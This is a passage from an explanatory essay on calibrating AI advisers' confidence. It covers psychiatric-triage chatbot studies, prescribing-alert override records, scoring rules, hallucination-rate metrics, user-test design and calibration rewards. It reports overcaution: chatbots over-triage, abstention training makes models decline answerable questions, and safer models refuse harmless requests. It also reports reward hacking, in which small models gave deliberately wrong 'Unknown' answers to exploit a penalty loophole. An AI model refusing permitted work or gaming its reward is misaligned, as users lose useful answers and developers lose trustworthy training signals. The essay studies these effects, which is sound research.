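*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that over-triage and underconfidence are different. The study tested each chatbot on 112 invented cases, evenly divided between four levels of urgency. For each case, the chatbot chose a level and rated its confidence as low, medium or high.

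The chatbots under-triaged 23 of the 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. They often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly, but assigned the lower level because the patient wasn't suicidal or violent. In 763 of their 786 total errors, the recommendation was too urgent.

The chatbots gave high confidence ratings 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 missed emergencies, but chose the intended level only about 53% of the time. If their caution had come from doubt, we might expect many low or medium ratings. Their stated confidence was, if anything, too high, even though their advice was too cautious. A user couldn't have used the ratings to decide which advice to question.

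Some of the 786 errors are debatable. Two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58% of the time. The chatbots still tended to over-triage when the researchers scored them against the clinicians' ratings.

The chatbots' main problem was where they set the boundaries between urgency levels. They ranked the cases by urgency about equally well, but those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out how to relabel each chatbot's answers, which might mean changing "within 24–48 hours" to "within a week". On newly written messages about the same patients, relabelling raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2% without increasing the number of missed emergencies. It might work less well for new patients.

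### What doctors do with frequent warnings

Over-triage may cause more harm if people learn to ignore the advice. Hospitals have decades of relevant records, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. A doctor can change the prescription or override the warning.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of warnings. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. This share depended heavily on the type of warning. At least 63% of overrides of allergy warnings were appropriate in every study that judged them, while the share for drug interaction warnings ranged from 0% to 95%.

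Doctors who override a warning may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors in a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings. But in 33% of those overrides, the doctor's stated reason was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in another 27.1%, that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If the doctors did what they wrote, most of the overridden warnings changed the patient's care.

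Still, doctors do override warnings they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings at American primary care practices between 2009 and 2011. Doctors accepted 40% of them, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of the overrides appropriate. If that share held for all overrides, doctors wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 warnings. Even if all 40 they accepted deserved a response, they would have missed about a third of the warnings that did. The true share missed may be lower, because the sample came from the 62 doctors who overrode warnings most often. Some of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

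These records don't prove that weak warnings teach doctors to ignore strong ones, though it's plausible. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors overrode 87.3% of the most severe interaction warnings. More than half of those warnings were about combining an anti-nausea drug with others that affect heart rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5% of these, so they overrode at most about 78% of the rest. That is still high, but one very common warning raised the overall rate.

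Doctors in the American practices, which had removed many unimportant warnings, accepted 40% of warnings, compared with about 8% in the Saudi hospital. But removing warnings that doctors would have overridden raises the acceptance rate even if doctors pay no more attention to the rest, so this comparison also can't show whether weak warnings make doctors less attentive to strong ones. A better test would vary the number of weak warnings and measure how doctors respond to the same strong ones.

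### A low threshold or an understated probability

Doctors may ignore a warning because the software warns at very low risks or because it understates a serious risk. Warning at low risks may not be a mistake. Suppose a hospital's software warns doctors whenever the risk of a dangerous reaction is above 2%, and 5% of the patients it warns about would have one. If the software gives these patients' average risk as 5%, it is calibrated, even though 95% of its warnings are false alarms.

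If the software shows 1% instead, it understates the risk, and a doctor with a threshold of 2% will wrongly go ahead with the prescription. Raising the alert threshold would remove some warnings and leave the number on the others too low. Correcting the number would keep every warning and let the doctor judge each one properly. An override rate can't distinguish these two problems, because it doesn't include the stated risk or how often the reaction would have happened.

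### An example with 1,000 patients

To see how thresholds, fatigue and underconfidence differ, imagine that 1,000 people ask an AI whether to go to the emergency department, and 50 of them have emergencies:

| True risk | Patients | Emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 |
| 2% | 200 | 4 |
| About 0.2% | 600 | 1 |

Suppose a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, so people should go if their risk is above about 5%. The table below compares several possibilities, counting each needless visit as 1 and each missed emergency as 20:

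| Advice and response | Missed emergencies | Needless visits | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated AI, 50% threshold, everyone follows the advice | 20 | 20 | 420 |
| Calibrated AI, 5% threshold, everyone follows the advice | 5 | 155 | 255 |
| Same, but a third ignore every warning | 20 | 103 | 503 |
| Same, but a third ignore only warnings about a 10% risk | 10 | 110 | 310 |
| Underconfident AI (a = 0.5), 5% threshold, everyone follows the advice | 1 | 351 | 371 |

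Lowering a calibrated AI's threshold for sending people to hospital from 50% to 5% catches 15 more emergencies but adds 135 needless visits. This is worthwhile if a missed emergency is more than nine times as bad as a needless visit. An auditor would find that 155 of the 200 people the AI sent to hospital at the lower threshold didn't need to go, even though its probabilities were correct.

If a third of users ignore its warnings, the lower threshold misses as many emergencies as the higher one does when everyone follows its warnings, and it still causes 83 more needless visits. At these costs, the higher threshold is better once more than about 22% of users ignore the lower threshold's warnings, provided everyone would follow the higher threshold's rarer ones. If users would ignore the same share of warnings at either threshold, the lower one is still better.

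Clear probabilities could limit the damage. If the AI tells people whether their risk is 60% or 10%, those who are tired of weak warnings may still respond to strong ones. With this change, missed emergencies fall by half from the third row of the table to the fourth.

The underconfident AI uses the same 5% threshold but states a 2% risk as 12.5%, so it also sends the 200 patients in that group to hospital. It catches four more emergencies than the calibrated AI but causes 196 more needless visits, which leaves users worse off by the equivalent of 116 needless visits. About one in eight of its warnings is right, compared with more than one in five for the calibrated AI, so users may tire of them sooner. If half the users stopped heeding the warnings, about half of the 50 emergencies would go untreated, more than with the calibrated AI at a 50% threshold.

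## How to evaluate advice when errors cost unequally

The underconfident AI in that example missed only one emergency, so an auditor who counted missed emergencies would have ranked it first. An auditor who checked only how well it ordered patients by risk would have found it as good as the calibrated AI. To detect its harm to users, an auditor would have to count both kinds of mistake and weight each by its severity.

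### The direction of the error

Accuracy leaves out stated confidence altogether, and expected calibration error leaves out its direction. A signed version of the calibration error restores the direction:

signed calibration error = share of answers that are right − average stated confidence

A positive result means underconfidence. For the adviser in the first section's table it is 82% − 62%, or +20 points.

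Underconfidence and overconfidence can cancel out in a single signed figure. Suppose an AI gives 50 answers at 60% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives another 50 at 90% confidence and gets 70% right. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its signed error is zero. Yet a user who acts only on answers given with at least 75% confidence would ignore the more accurate half and act on the less accurate half. Reporting the two errors separately is safer. Here, that gives 10 points of each, because each 20-point gap applies to half the answers. Adding the two gives the ordinary calibration error, and subtracting one from the other gives the signed error.

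Measuring the signed error of yes-or-no forecasts requires first converting each probability into confidence in the more likely outcome. The first section's rain forecaster was too high on half the days and too low on the rest, so the signed error of the raw probabilities is zero. After conversion, the signed error is the correct +20 points.

Calibration error is also a poor measure of how good the answers are. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a model that always states 0% confidence has a perfect calibration error if its answers are always wrong and the worst possible calibration error if they are always right. The model that is always right is as underconfident as a model can be, but anyone who knew its record would be glad to have its advice.

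### Hallucination rates and silent models

Many developers report a "hallucination rate" instead. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI model comparison firm Artificial Analysis, this rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. The second number includes questions the model declined to answer or answered only in part. A model that never answers therefore has a hallucination rate of zero.

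The test also reports accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. From the published figures we can work out the rest of this table, which is rounded:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
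| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable gives about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. Someone who can't tell which answers are wrong is better off with Fable if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. Otherwise, Carbon is the better choice. Judged by hallucination rate alone, Carbon would look better for everyone.

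Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. That means Argon got at most about 48% of the questions right and declined or only partly answered at least half of them. We can't tell whether it was underconfident, because the test doesn't show how many of the answers it withheld would have been right. But Argon would be a better choice than Carbon only for a user who considers a wrong answer several times as harmful as a right one is useful.

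A lower hallucination rate doesn't have to mean fewer right answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate.

The firm's overall index treats abstention strangely. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test carries 10% of the index and "1 - Hallucination Rate" carries 5%. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of these 15 points, as many as one that answered every question and got half of them right. An earlier version of the index was more extreme. VentureBeat reported that each part then carried 6.25%, so a silent model would have beaten one that answered everything and was right 99% of the time. (A silent model would still do badly on the index as a whole, since most of it comes from other tests.)

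A right answer can lower the index. If Fable had correctly answered one more question in 100 instead of declining it, its accuracy would have risen by a point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its 22 wrong answers would then have been a share of the 31 questions it didn't get right, instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would have risen too, subtracting 0.11. For Carbon, by the same calculation, an extra answer raises the index on average only if it is at least 58% likely to be right. For a user, the threshold at which an answer is worth giving doesn't depend on how the adviser did on other questions.

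Sadi and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting both coverage, the share of questions a model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In their study of hedging, removing a key detail from the questions cut coverage from 98.3% to 66.3% and raised selective risk from 39.1% to 52.0%.

Their data also show how easily an evaluation can count caution as error. Both raters had marked as wrong many replies that only asked for the missing detail. The raters agreed closely, so the usual reliability check didn't reveal this. A later audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions.

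### Scores that reward accurate probabilities

If an AI gives probabilities, an evaluator can use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score from the section on forecasting. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. The plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards overconfidence. If the true chance of a leak is 70% and an AI states q, the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when the AI states 100%.

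Every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events combines the losses of many imaginary users with different action thresholds. Take a user with threshold c, and scale her costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. She acts if the stated probability q is above c. If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below q has acted needlessly. Adding up their costs gives q²/2. If the event does happen, everyone with a threshold above q has failed to act, and their costs add up to (1 − q)²/2. Doubling these gives exactly the Brier score:

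Brier score = 2 × average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1

The bettor who faced every price equally often was one such spread of users. Other proper rules give some thresholds more weight than others:

score = sum over all thresholds of weight(c) × loss(c)

The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast probability q by −ln(q) when the event happens and by −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. Its weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 101 at a threshold of 1% and only 4 at 50%, so the score mostly reflects users for whom one mistake is far worse than the other.

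A real user has one threshold for each decision, and an average over everyone else's can be misleading. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 damp stains. The true risk of a leak is 5% for 400 of them, 20% for 300 and 80% for 300. As before, the underconfident AI halves the log-odds (a = 0.5) and the overconfident one doubles them (a = 2):

| | Calibrated | Underconfident | Overconfident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
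| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.380 | 0.439 | 0.488 |

The Brier score rates the underconfident AI slightly worse than the overconfident one, while the logarithmic score rates the overconfident AI much worse. Both scores are proper, and both correctly put the calibrated AI first. They rank the other two differently because they weight users differently, so an evaluator who picks one score is also making a choice about stakes, perhaps without noticing.

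### Net benefit at one threshold

Clinical statisticians deal with this by calculating the value of a prediction at a particular threshold. The measure is called net benefit:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × c / (1 − c)) / number of cases

A true alarm is a case where the user acts and the problem is real. The fraction c / (1 − c), where c is the user's threshold for acting, converts false alarms into an equivalent number of true alarms. At a threshold of 10% the fraction is 1/9, because someone with that threshold accepts nine needless calls to catch one leak.

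Suppose some of the homeowners are deciding whether to call a plumber, with a threshold of 10%, and others whether to have the wall opened up, with a threshold of 75%. This table gives the net benefit per 1,000 stains, in leaks caught:

| Threshold | Calibrated | Underconfident | Overconfident | Act on every stain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (call a plumber) | 267 | 244 | 233 | 244 |
| 75% (open the wall) | 60 | 0 | 60 | −1,720 |

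If users call about any stain with a stated leak risk above 10%, the underconfident AI's advice doesn't help them. It states 19% for even the safest stains, so they call about every one. The overconfident AI states 6% for stains with a 20% risk, so its users miss 60 leaks and do worse than if they had called about every stain. At $900 per missed leak and $100 per needless call, underconfidence costs $20 per stain and overconfidence costs $30.

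When users need 75% confidence to open a wall, overconfidence does no harm, because the overconfident AI's users open the same walls as the calibrated AI's. The underconfident AI never states more than 67%, so its users leave every wall closed and lose the entire benefit. Choosing between these two AIs by Brier score would mean picking the overconfident one, which is right for people deciding whether to open a wall but wrong for people deciding whether to call a plumber.

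An evaluator should fix the thresholds before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could report whichever threshold makes its model look best. When users' stakes vary, a curve of net benefit over a plausible range of thresholds is better than a single figure.

### Declaring the penalty for a wrong answer

Most tests of language models mark answers right or wrong instead of asking for probabilities, and they usually mark "I don't know" as wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. When "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, a guess can't lose points, so a model does best if it never abstains.

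They propose that the question itself should state how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k, and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is above zero when

p > k / (1 + k)

This is the action threshold again, with "answer" as the action. It is 50% when k is 1, 75% when k is 3, and 90% when k is 9. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

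The 2026 paper tested the idea on 4,326 short factual questions. Stating a penalty of 1 improved the scores of all four models tested. Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. But the models, which are now about a year old, were so overconfident that when the penalty was 3 or 9, they all had negative scores and would have done better to answer no questions.

The penalty for wrong answers can also decide whether a safety measure looks worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. But its scores with a penalty of 1 imply that the measure removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions. It therefore helps anyone for whom a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as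 a right one does good.

### When the penalty doesn't fit the user

Suppose a developer tunes a system with a penalty of k = 9 points for a wrong answer and a reward of 1 point for a right one, so that it answers only when it is at least 90% sure. A user asks a question that the system is 80% likely to answer correctly. By the system's own scoring, answering is worth 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1 and abstaining is worth 0, so it abstains.

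But for this user, a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good. If a right answer is worth 1 to her, an answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she loses 0.6 when the system withholds it. If the system withholds many answers whose chances of being right are spread evenly between 50% and 90%, she loses an average of 0.4 per answer. If she had a 60% chance of getting the 80% question right by herself, her own judgment is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and her loss on that question falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

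The opposite mismatch is worse in this case. If a system tuned to k = 1 gave the 80% answer to a user whose k is 9, and she relied on it, she would lose one point on average.

The system can serve both users by giving the answer and truthfully saying that it is 80% sure. The first user can then act on the answer, and the second can ignore it. If the system abstains, neither user can make that choice. Some people disregard warnings of low confidence, and Kalai and colleagues think it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from them. That worry is reasonable, but in the experiments described earlier, plenty of people made the opposite mistake and rejected right answers because the AI sounded unsure.

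Underconfidence adds a separate loss. A system with a = 0.5 and a target threshold of 90% withholds its answer unless the answer is 98.8% likely to be right. Even the user with k = 9 loses, because she never sees an answer that is 95% likely to be right, which would be worth 0.5 to her.

To detect underconfidence, an evaluator needs to know what the system would have said when it withheld an answer. The simplest way to find out is to ask the same questions again with no penalty for wrong answers, so that the system has no reason to withhold them. If the answers it first withheld are right more often than its threshold for answering requires, the system was underconfident.

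Kalai and colleagues' results for two smaller OpenAI models allow a rough version of this check. When the question mentioned no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it scored higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many mistakes. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

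GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, which was justified for almost any user because only one in ten of the withheld answers was correct. Instructing it to guess produced about 62 more answers per 100 questions but only about six more correct ones. Even without that instruction, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so it was still overconfident for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one.

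Scoring advice under stated penalties has two limits. Real users rarely state a penalty, so a model that responds perfectly to stated stakes may still misjudge them in ordinary conversation. The scoring also has only three outcomes, so "I think it's Paris" gets the same score as "It's Paris", even though the hedge could harm the reader, depending on what they do next.

### A test with users

All these measures assume that people take an AI's confidence at face value and act on it sensibly. The experiments in earlier sections show that they often don't, so the only direct way to measure what users lose is to watch them make decisions.

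Suppose a developer has descriptions and photographs of 600 damp stains, the AI's advice on each, and a record of what plumbers later found. It uses 300 cases to work out how the AI's stated confidence should be corrected and keeps the other 300 for the test. It then assigns people at random to three groups:

- **Original advice:** the AI's assessment with the confidence it actually stated.
- **Recalibrated advice:** the same assessment in the same words, with only the confidence corrected.
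- **No advice:** the photograph and description alone.

User loss is the value of decisions in the recalibrated group minus the value of decisions in the original group. Comparing the original group with the group without advice shows whether the original advice was worth having.

Each case should state what each error costs, and the developer should also assign these costs at random. In some cases, a missed leak might take 90 cents from the participant's bonus and a needless call 10 cents. In others, the two errors would cost the same, or the needless action would cost more. If underconfidence leads people to act too much under one set of costs and too little under another, the effects could cancel out in the average over all cases, making underconfidence look harmless.

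Real money makes people take the consequences of errors more seriously, but a few cents can't reproduce the fear of a flooded kitchen or a heart attack. Researchers can't ethically give some patients medical advice with confidence figures that the researchers know are wrong. They can use invented cases with stated stakes, as the triage audits did, and check the results against low-risk decisions that people really face.

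The main result should be decision value, meaning the total cost of misses and needless actions, plus the time people spend. Three other figures help to explain it:

| Measure | Calculation |
| --- | --- |
| Disuse | Of the cases where a person started with the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, the share where they ended wrong |
| Misuse | Of the cases where a person started with the right answer and the AI had the wrong one, the share where they ended wrong |
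| Time | Seconds per decision, including any checking |

Simple percentages are easier to use than some of the indices in the literature. The index that Fregosi and colleagues used clearly shows the direction of a bias, but not how many right answers people lost.

Counting disuse and misuse works for questions with one right answer, but it can mislead when the advice concerns a risk, because it records every sensible precaution that turned out to be needless as a mistake. Decision value treats cautious people fairly over many cases. When they call about possible leaks, for example, the benefit of catching real ones makes up for the needless calls.

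Both measures also require people to answer before they see the advice, which few users do in ordinary life. Giving a first answer may make people more reluctant to change their minds. To test this, the developer could ask only half of each group for a first answer and check whether the other half responds to the advice in the same way.

The developer should report results separately for each set of costs and each confidence band. The bands must cover the same cases in every group, so the developer should sort cases by their corrected probability. If it sorted them by the number on the screen, "60%" would cover one set of stains in the original group and a riskier or safer set in the recalibrated one.

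### How many people to test

The photograph experiment by Li and colleagues gives an idea of the numbers. The confidence interval for the harm from underconfidence implies that people's gains in accuracy had a standard deviation of about 7.7 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level, a test needs roughly

people per group = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

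Detecting a loss as large as theirs, 5.4 points, takes about 33 people per group. Detecting a loss of 2 points takes about 240. To detect a 2-point loss within each of four confidence bands, the developer would need roughly 950 per group, because each person would see only a quarter as many cases in each band.

Unequal costs make advice harder to evaluate, because a few expensive mistakes cause most of the random variation in the results. Suppose people miss a leak in 2% of decisions, at a cost of 9, and call needlessly in 20%, at a cost of 1. Misses account for less than half the average cost but nearly all of its random variation. Detecting a 10% fall in average cost would take about 18,500 decisions per group, or more than 600 people judging 30 stains each.

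Answers from the same person also tend to be similar, which raises the numbers further. Fregosi and colleagues treated their participants' answers as independent because the correlation was small, at 0.04 for first answers and 0.01 for final ones. But each participant answered 20 puzzles, so a correlation of 0.04 multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + 19 × 0.04 = 1.76, which has the same effect as losing more than 40% of the answers.

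One way to reduce the noise is to score each decision by its expected cost instead of its actual cost. If stains of a certain kind turn out to be leaks 20% of the time, ignoring one would cost 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, whether or not that stain was a leak. But people would then get no credit for noticing something the AI had missed, so the results should include the actual costs too.

### Users who learn

A one-hour test might overstate or understate the loss over a year of use. Li and Steyvers's participants learned to correct an underconfident AI, but they had immediate feedback. A realistic test would give feedback only when users would normally get it.

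The developer should report early and late decisions separately and give each participant only one kind of advice. Fregosi and colleagues showed everyone both well-calibrated and badly calibrated advice, which requires fewer participants but lets each kind affect how people respond to the other.

Recalibrating an AI can also temporarily harm users who have learned to adjust for its underconfidence. Suppose a regular user has learned to double the AI's log-odds, so she reads a stated 75% as 90%. If the developer recalibrates the AI without telling her, it will state 90% and she will read it as 98.8%, which makes her overconfident even though the AI is now calibrated. To measure this effect, the developer could add a fourth group that switches from the original advice to the recalibrated version halfway through, and tell only some of its members about the change.

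### Simulated users

Since tests with people are slow and expensive, developers will want to replace some of them with simulations. The net-benefit table above is already a simple simulation in which users believe every number and act on it perfectly. More realistic simulations can include users who discount advice, overrate themselves or learn from feedback.

A model of users can predict results well. In the fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used the first stage's accuracy figures to predict the results of the five ways of dividing the work, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result. But the method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the true probability behind what they see. That assumption fails when advice is underconfident and people haven't yet learned to interpret it.

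A developer could also ask a language model to play the user. This would be cheap and might catch advice that is confusing or impossible to follow, but it probably wouldn't measure disuse well. A real user asks because she doesn't know the answer, while the simulated user may already have it or may share the adviser's mistakes. The model may also interpret phrases like "I think" as it was trained to, though real readers disagree widely about what they mean.

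The sensible way to check a simulation is to write down its predictions before running the test on people, as Agarwal and colleagues did. If a simulation has correctly predicted disuse and decision value for several versions of the advice, a developer can reasonably use it to discard bad drafts of the next version. The developer should still test the final version on people, particularly if the wording or the stakes have changed.

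## How to train advisers that err in neither direction

A developer who finds that an AI is underconfident can adjust its stated confidence after training or change the training that made it cautious. Either remedy can make the AI overconfident instead.

### Where misplaced confidence comes from

The best-tested cause of miscalibration leads to overconfidence. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers to many questions. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that nothing in this reward lowers a model's confidence in its wrong answers.

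In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67%, and its average confidence rose from 95% to 99%. The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed only because the answers improved. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that calibration can worsen when the answers don't improve. On six sets of questions unlike those in training, their model's accuracy hardly changed, and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

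*One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use as graders. All of them favoured wrong answers stated directly over wrong answers with a hedge. When the right answer carried a hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. These results count against a popular explanation for underconfidence, which is that human raters, or the automated graders that imitate them, teach models to hold back by punishing a confident mistake more than a withheld answer. They also fit the logic-puzzle experiment, where people found confident advice more useful. The reward-model study didn't train new models with these graders, so their effect on a finished chatbot is still a guess.

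Training a model to abstain makes it withhold right answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models before and after fine-tuning that taught them to decline questions they couldn't answer. After the training, the larger model declined 89.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57.0%. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on those fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The original version had been right on 52.4% of the 401 answerable questions that the trained version declined, so users lost about 210 right answers.

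The training also prevented wrong answers. We calculate from the published rates that it prevented between about 140 and 290, depending on how many questions the original version had already declined. The trade is therefore good for someone who finds a wrong answer much more harmful than a right one is useful, but bad for someone who doesn't mind checking answers. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this kind of training reduces one type of error only by increasing the other.

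Caution might also spread from dangerous subjects to ordinary ones. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of examples that teach it to answer questions about chest pain by hedging and recommending a doctor. The model could learn to hedge only about chest pain, or whenever someone wants advice, even about a tax deduction. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a test with 80,000 prompts in which models' safety correlated highly with their tendency to refuse harmless requests. That result is suggestive, but the test measured refusals rather than stated confidence, and models that differ in safety also differ in many other ways. A developer could test this more directly by training two copies of one model identically except for the high-stakes examples, then comparing their confidence on everyday questions.

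Later training can affect different forms of confidence in opposite ways. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made its stated confidence better calibrated but its internal probabilities less so.

### Why 80% is the best report

Damani and colleagues add a proper scoring rule to the usual reward. If the model states a confidence of c, it earns

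- 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

This is the ordinary reward minus the Brier score. For an answer that is right 80% of the time, the expected reward is

0.8 × [1 − (1 − c)²] − 0.2 × c² = 0.64 − (c − 0.8)²

The last term is zero when c is 80%. At any other value it lowers the reward, by the same amount for values equally far above and below 80%.

Now suppose the developer is especially worried about confident mistakes and multiplies the penalty for a wrong answer by four, to −4c². The expected reward becomes 1.6c − 1.6c², which is highest at 50%:

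| Stated confidence | Expected reward | With the penalty for wrong answers multiplied by four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Multiplying the penalty for wrong answers by m divides the odds of the best-scoring confidence report by m. If m is 4, the best-scoring report is 83% for an answer that deserves 95%, and 20% for one that deserves 50%. A developer who raises the penalty to reduce confident mistakes therefore trains the model to understate its confidence in everything.

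If the model instead loses an extra 4 points for every mistake, whatever its stated confidence, 80% is still the best confidence for it to report. But its expected reward for answering falls from 0.64 to −0.16, so if "I don't know" earns zero, the model does better by withholding the answer. Extra penalties for mistakes can therefore lead a model to understate its confidence if the penalties grow with stated confidence, or to abstain if they are flat.

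### Rewards for correctness and calibration together

A model could also keep its calibration score high by choosing answers that are sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward rules this out, because an answer that is more likely to be correct, given with calibrated confidence, always gets a higher reward. The proof depends on how heavily the reward weights calibration.

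Tan and colleagues show that too heavy a Brier penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt at a hard question. If the penalty is doubled for right and wrong answers alike, the model still does best to report its true confidence in whatever answer it gives. But an answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets zero.

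The small models trained with the doubled penalty learned to exploit this loophole. In a reading task with some of the sources removed, the doubled penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On a difficult mathematics set, accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero. Some answers read "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The doubled penalty did no harm on an easier mathematics set, so a developer who tested it only there could miss the problem.

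With the original weighting, the method works well on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from the same sort of reading task. The ordinary reward gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, and the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. On mathematics, accuracy was about the same under both rewards (72.9% and 72.7%), but the combined reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

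Most of the reduction in error comes from the reward. Asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. This may be why asking forecasting models to hedge less achieved so little.

Tan and colleagues report the signed calibration error, which is positive when a model is underconfident. They also designed rewards that lean to one side. In these the honest number is still the best report, but missing it by a given amount costs more in one direction than in the other, and a model that hasn't learned perfectly will tend to miss on the cheaper side. These are results for the easier mathematics set:

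| Reward | Accuracy | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 67.4% | −31.7 points | −4.1 | −66.4 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 66.8% | −2.4 | +9.2 | −19.3 |
| One that leans towards underconfidence | 67.7% | +4.2 | +12.3 | −10.7 |

The model trained with the Brier reward was underconfident on easy questions, where it was right 95% of the time and stated 86% confidence, and overconfident on hard ones, where it was right 31% of the time and stated 50%. These errors offset each other in the "all questions" column, which looks nearly perfect, but someone who asks only easy questions still gets an underconfident adviser.

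This happens because the model can't perfectly tell easy questions from hard ones, not really because of a fault in the reward. A model that made no distinction and stated 67% for everything would be calibrated overall, yet about 29 points underconfident on the easy questions and 36 points overconfident on the hard ones. The trained model could tell them apart much better than that. Making it more cautious across the board reduces overconfidence on hard questions but adds to underconfidence on easy ones, as the last row shows. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at recognising which questions it finds hard.

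Rewards designed to make a model lean towards underconfidence can also reduce its accuracy. On the difficult mathematics set, the most cautious reward cut accuracy from 42% to 26%, although in theory it gives the model no incentive to answer badly. On the unmodified reading task, even these rewards left the model overconfident by 11 or 12 points.

The models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots, and the researchers checked the models' stated confidence against answer keys. This comparison doesn't show whether people make better decisions with the retrained models. Newer variants change where the confidence number comes from. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* replaces the written number with one that training can adjust directly.

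### Correcting a finished model

A developer can also correct the model's confidence without changing the model, using questions with known answers that were held out from training. The model's answers stay the same, so accuracy can't fall.

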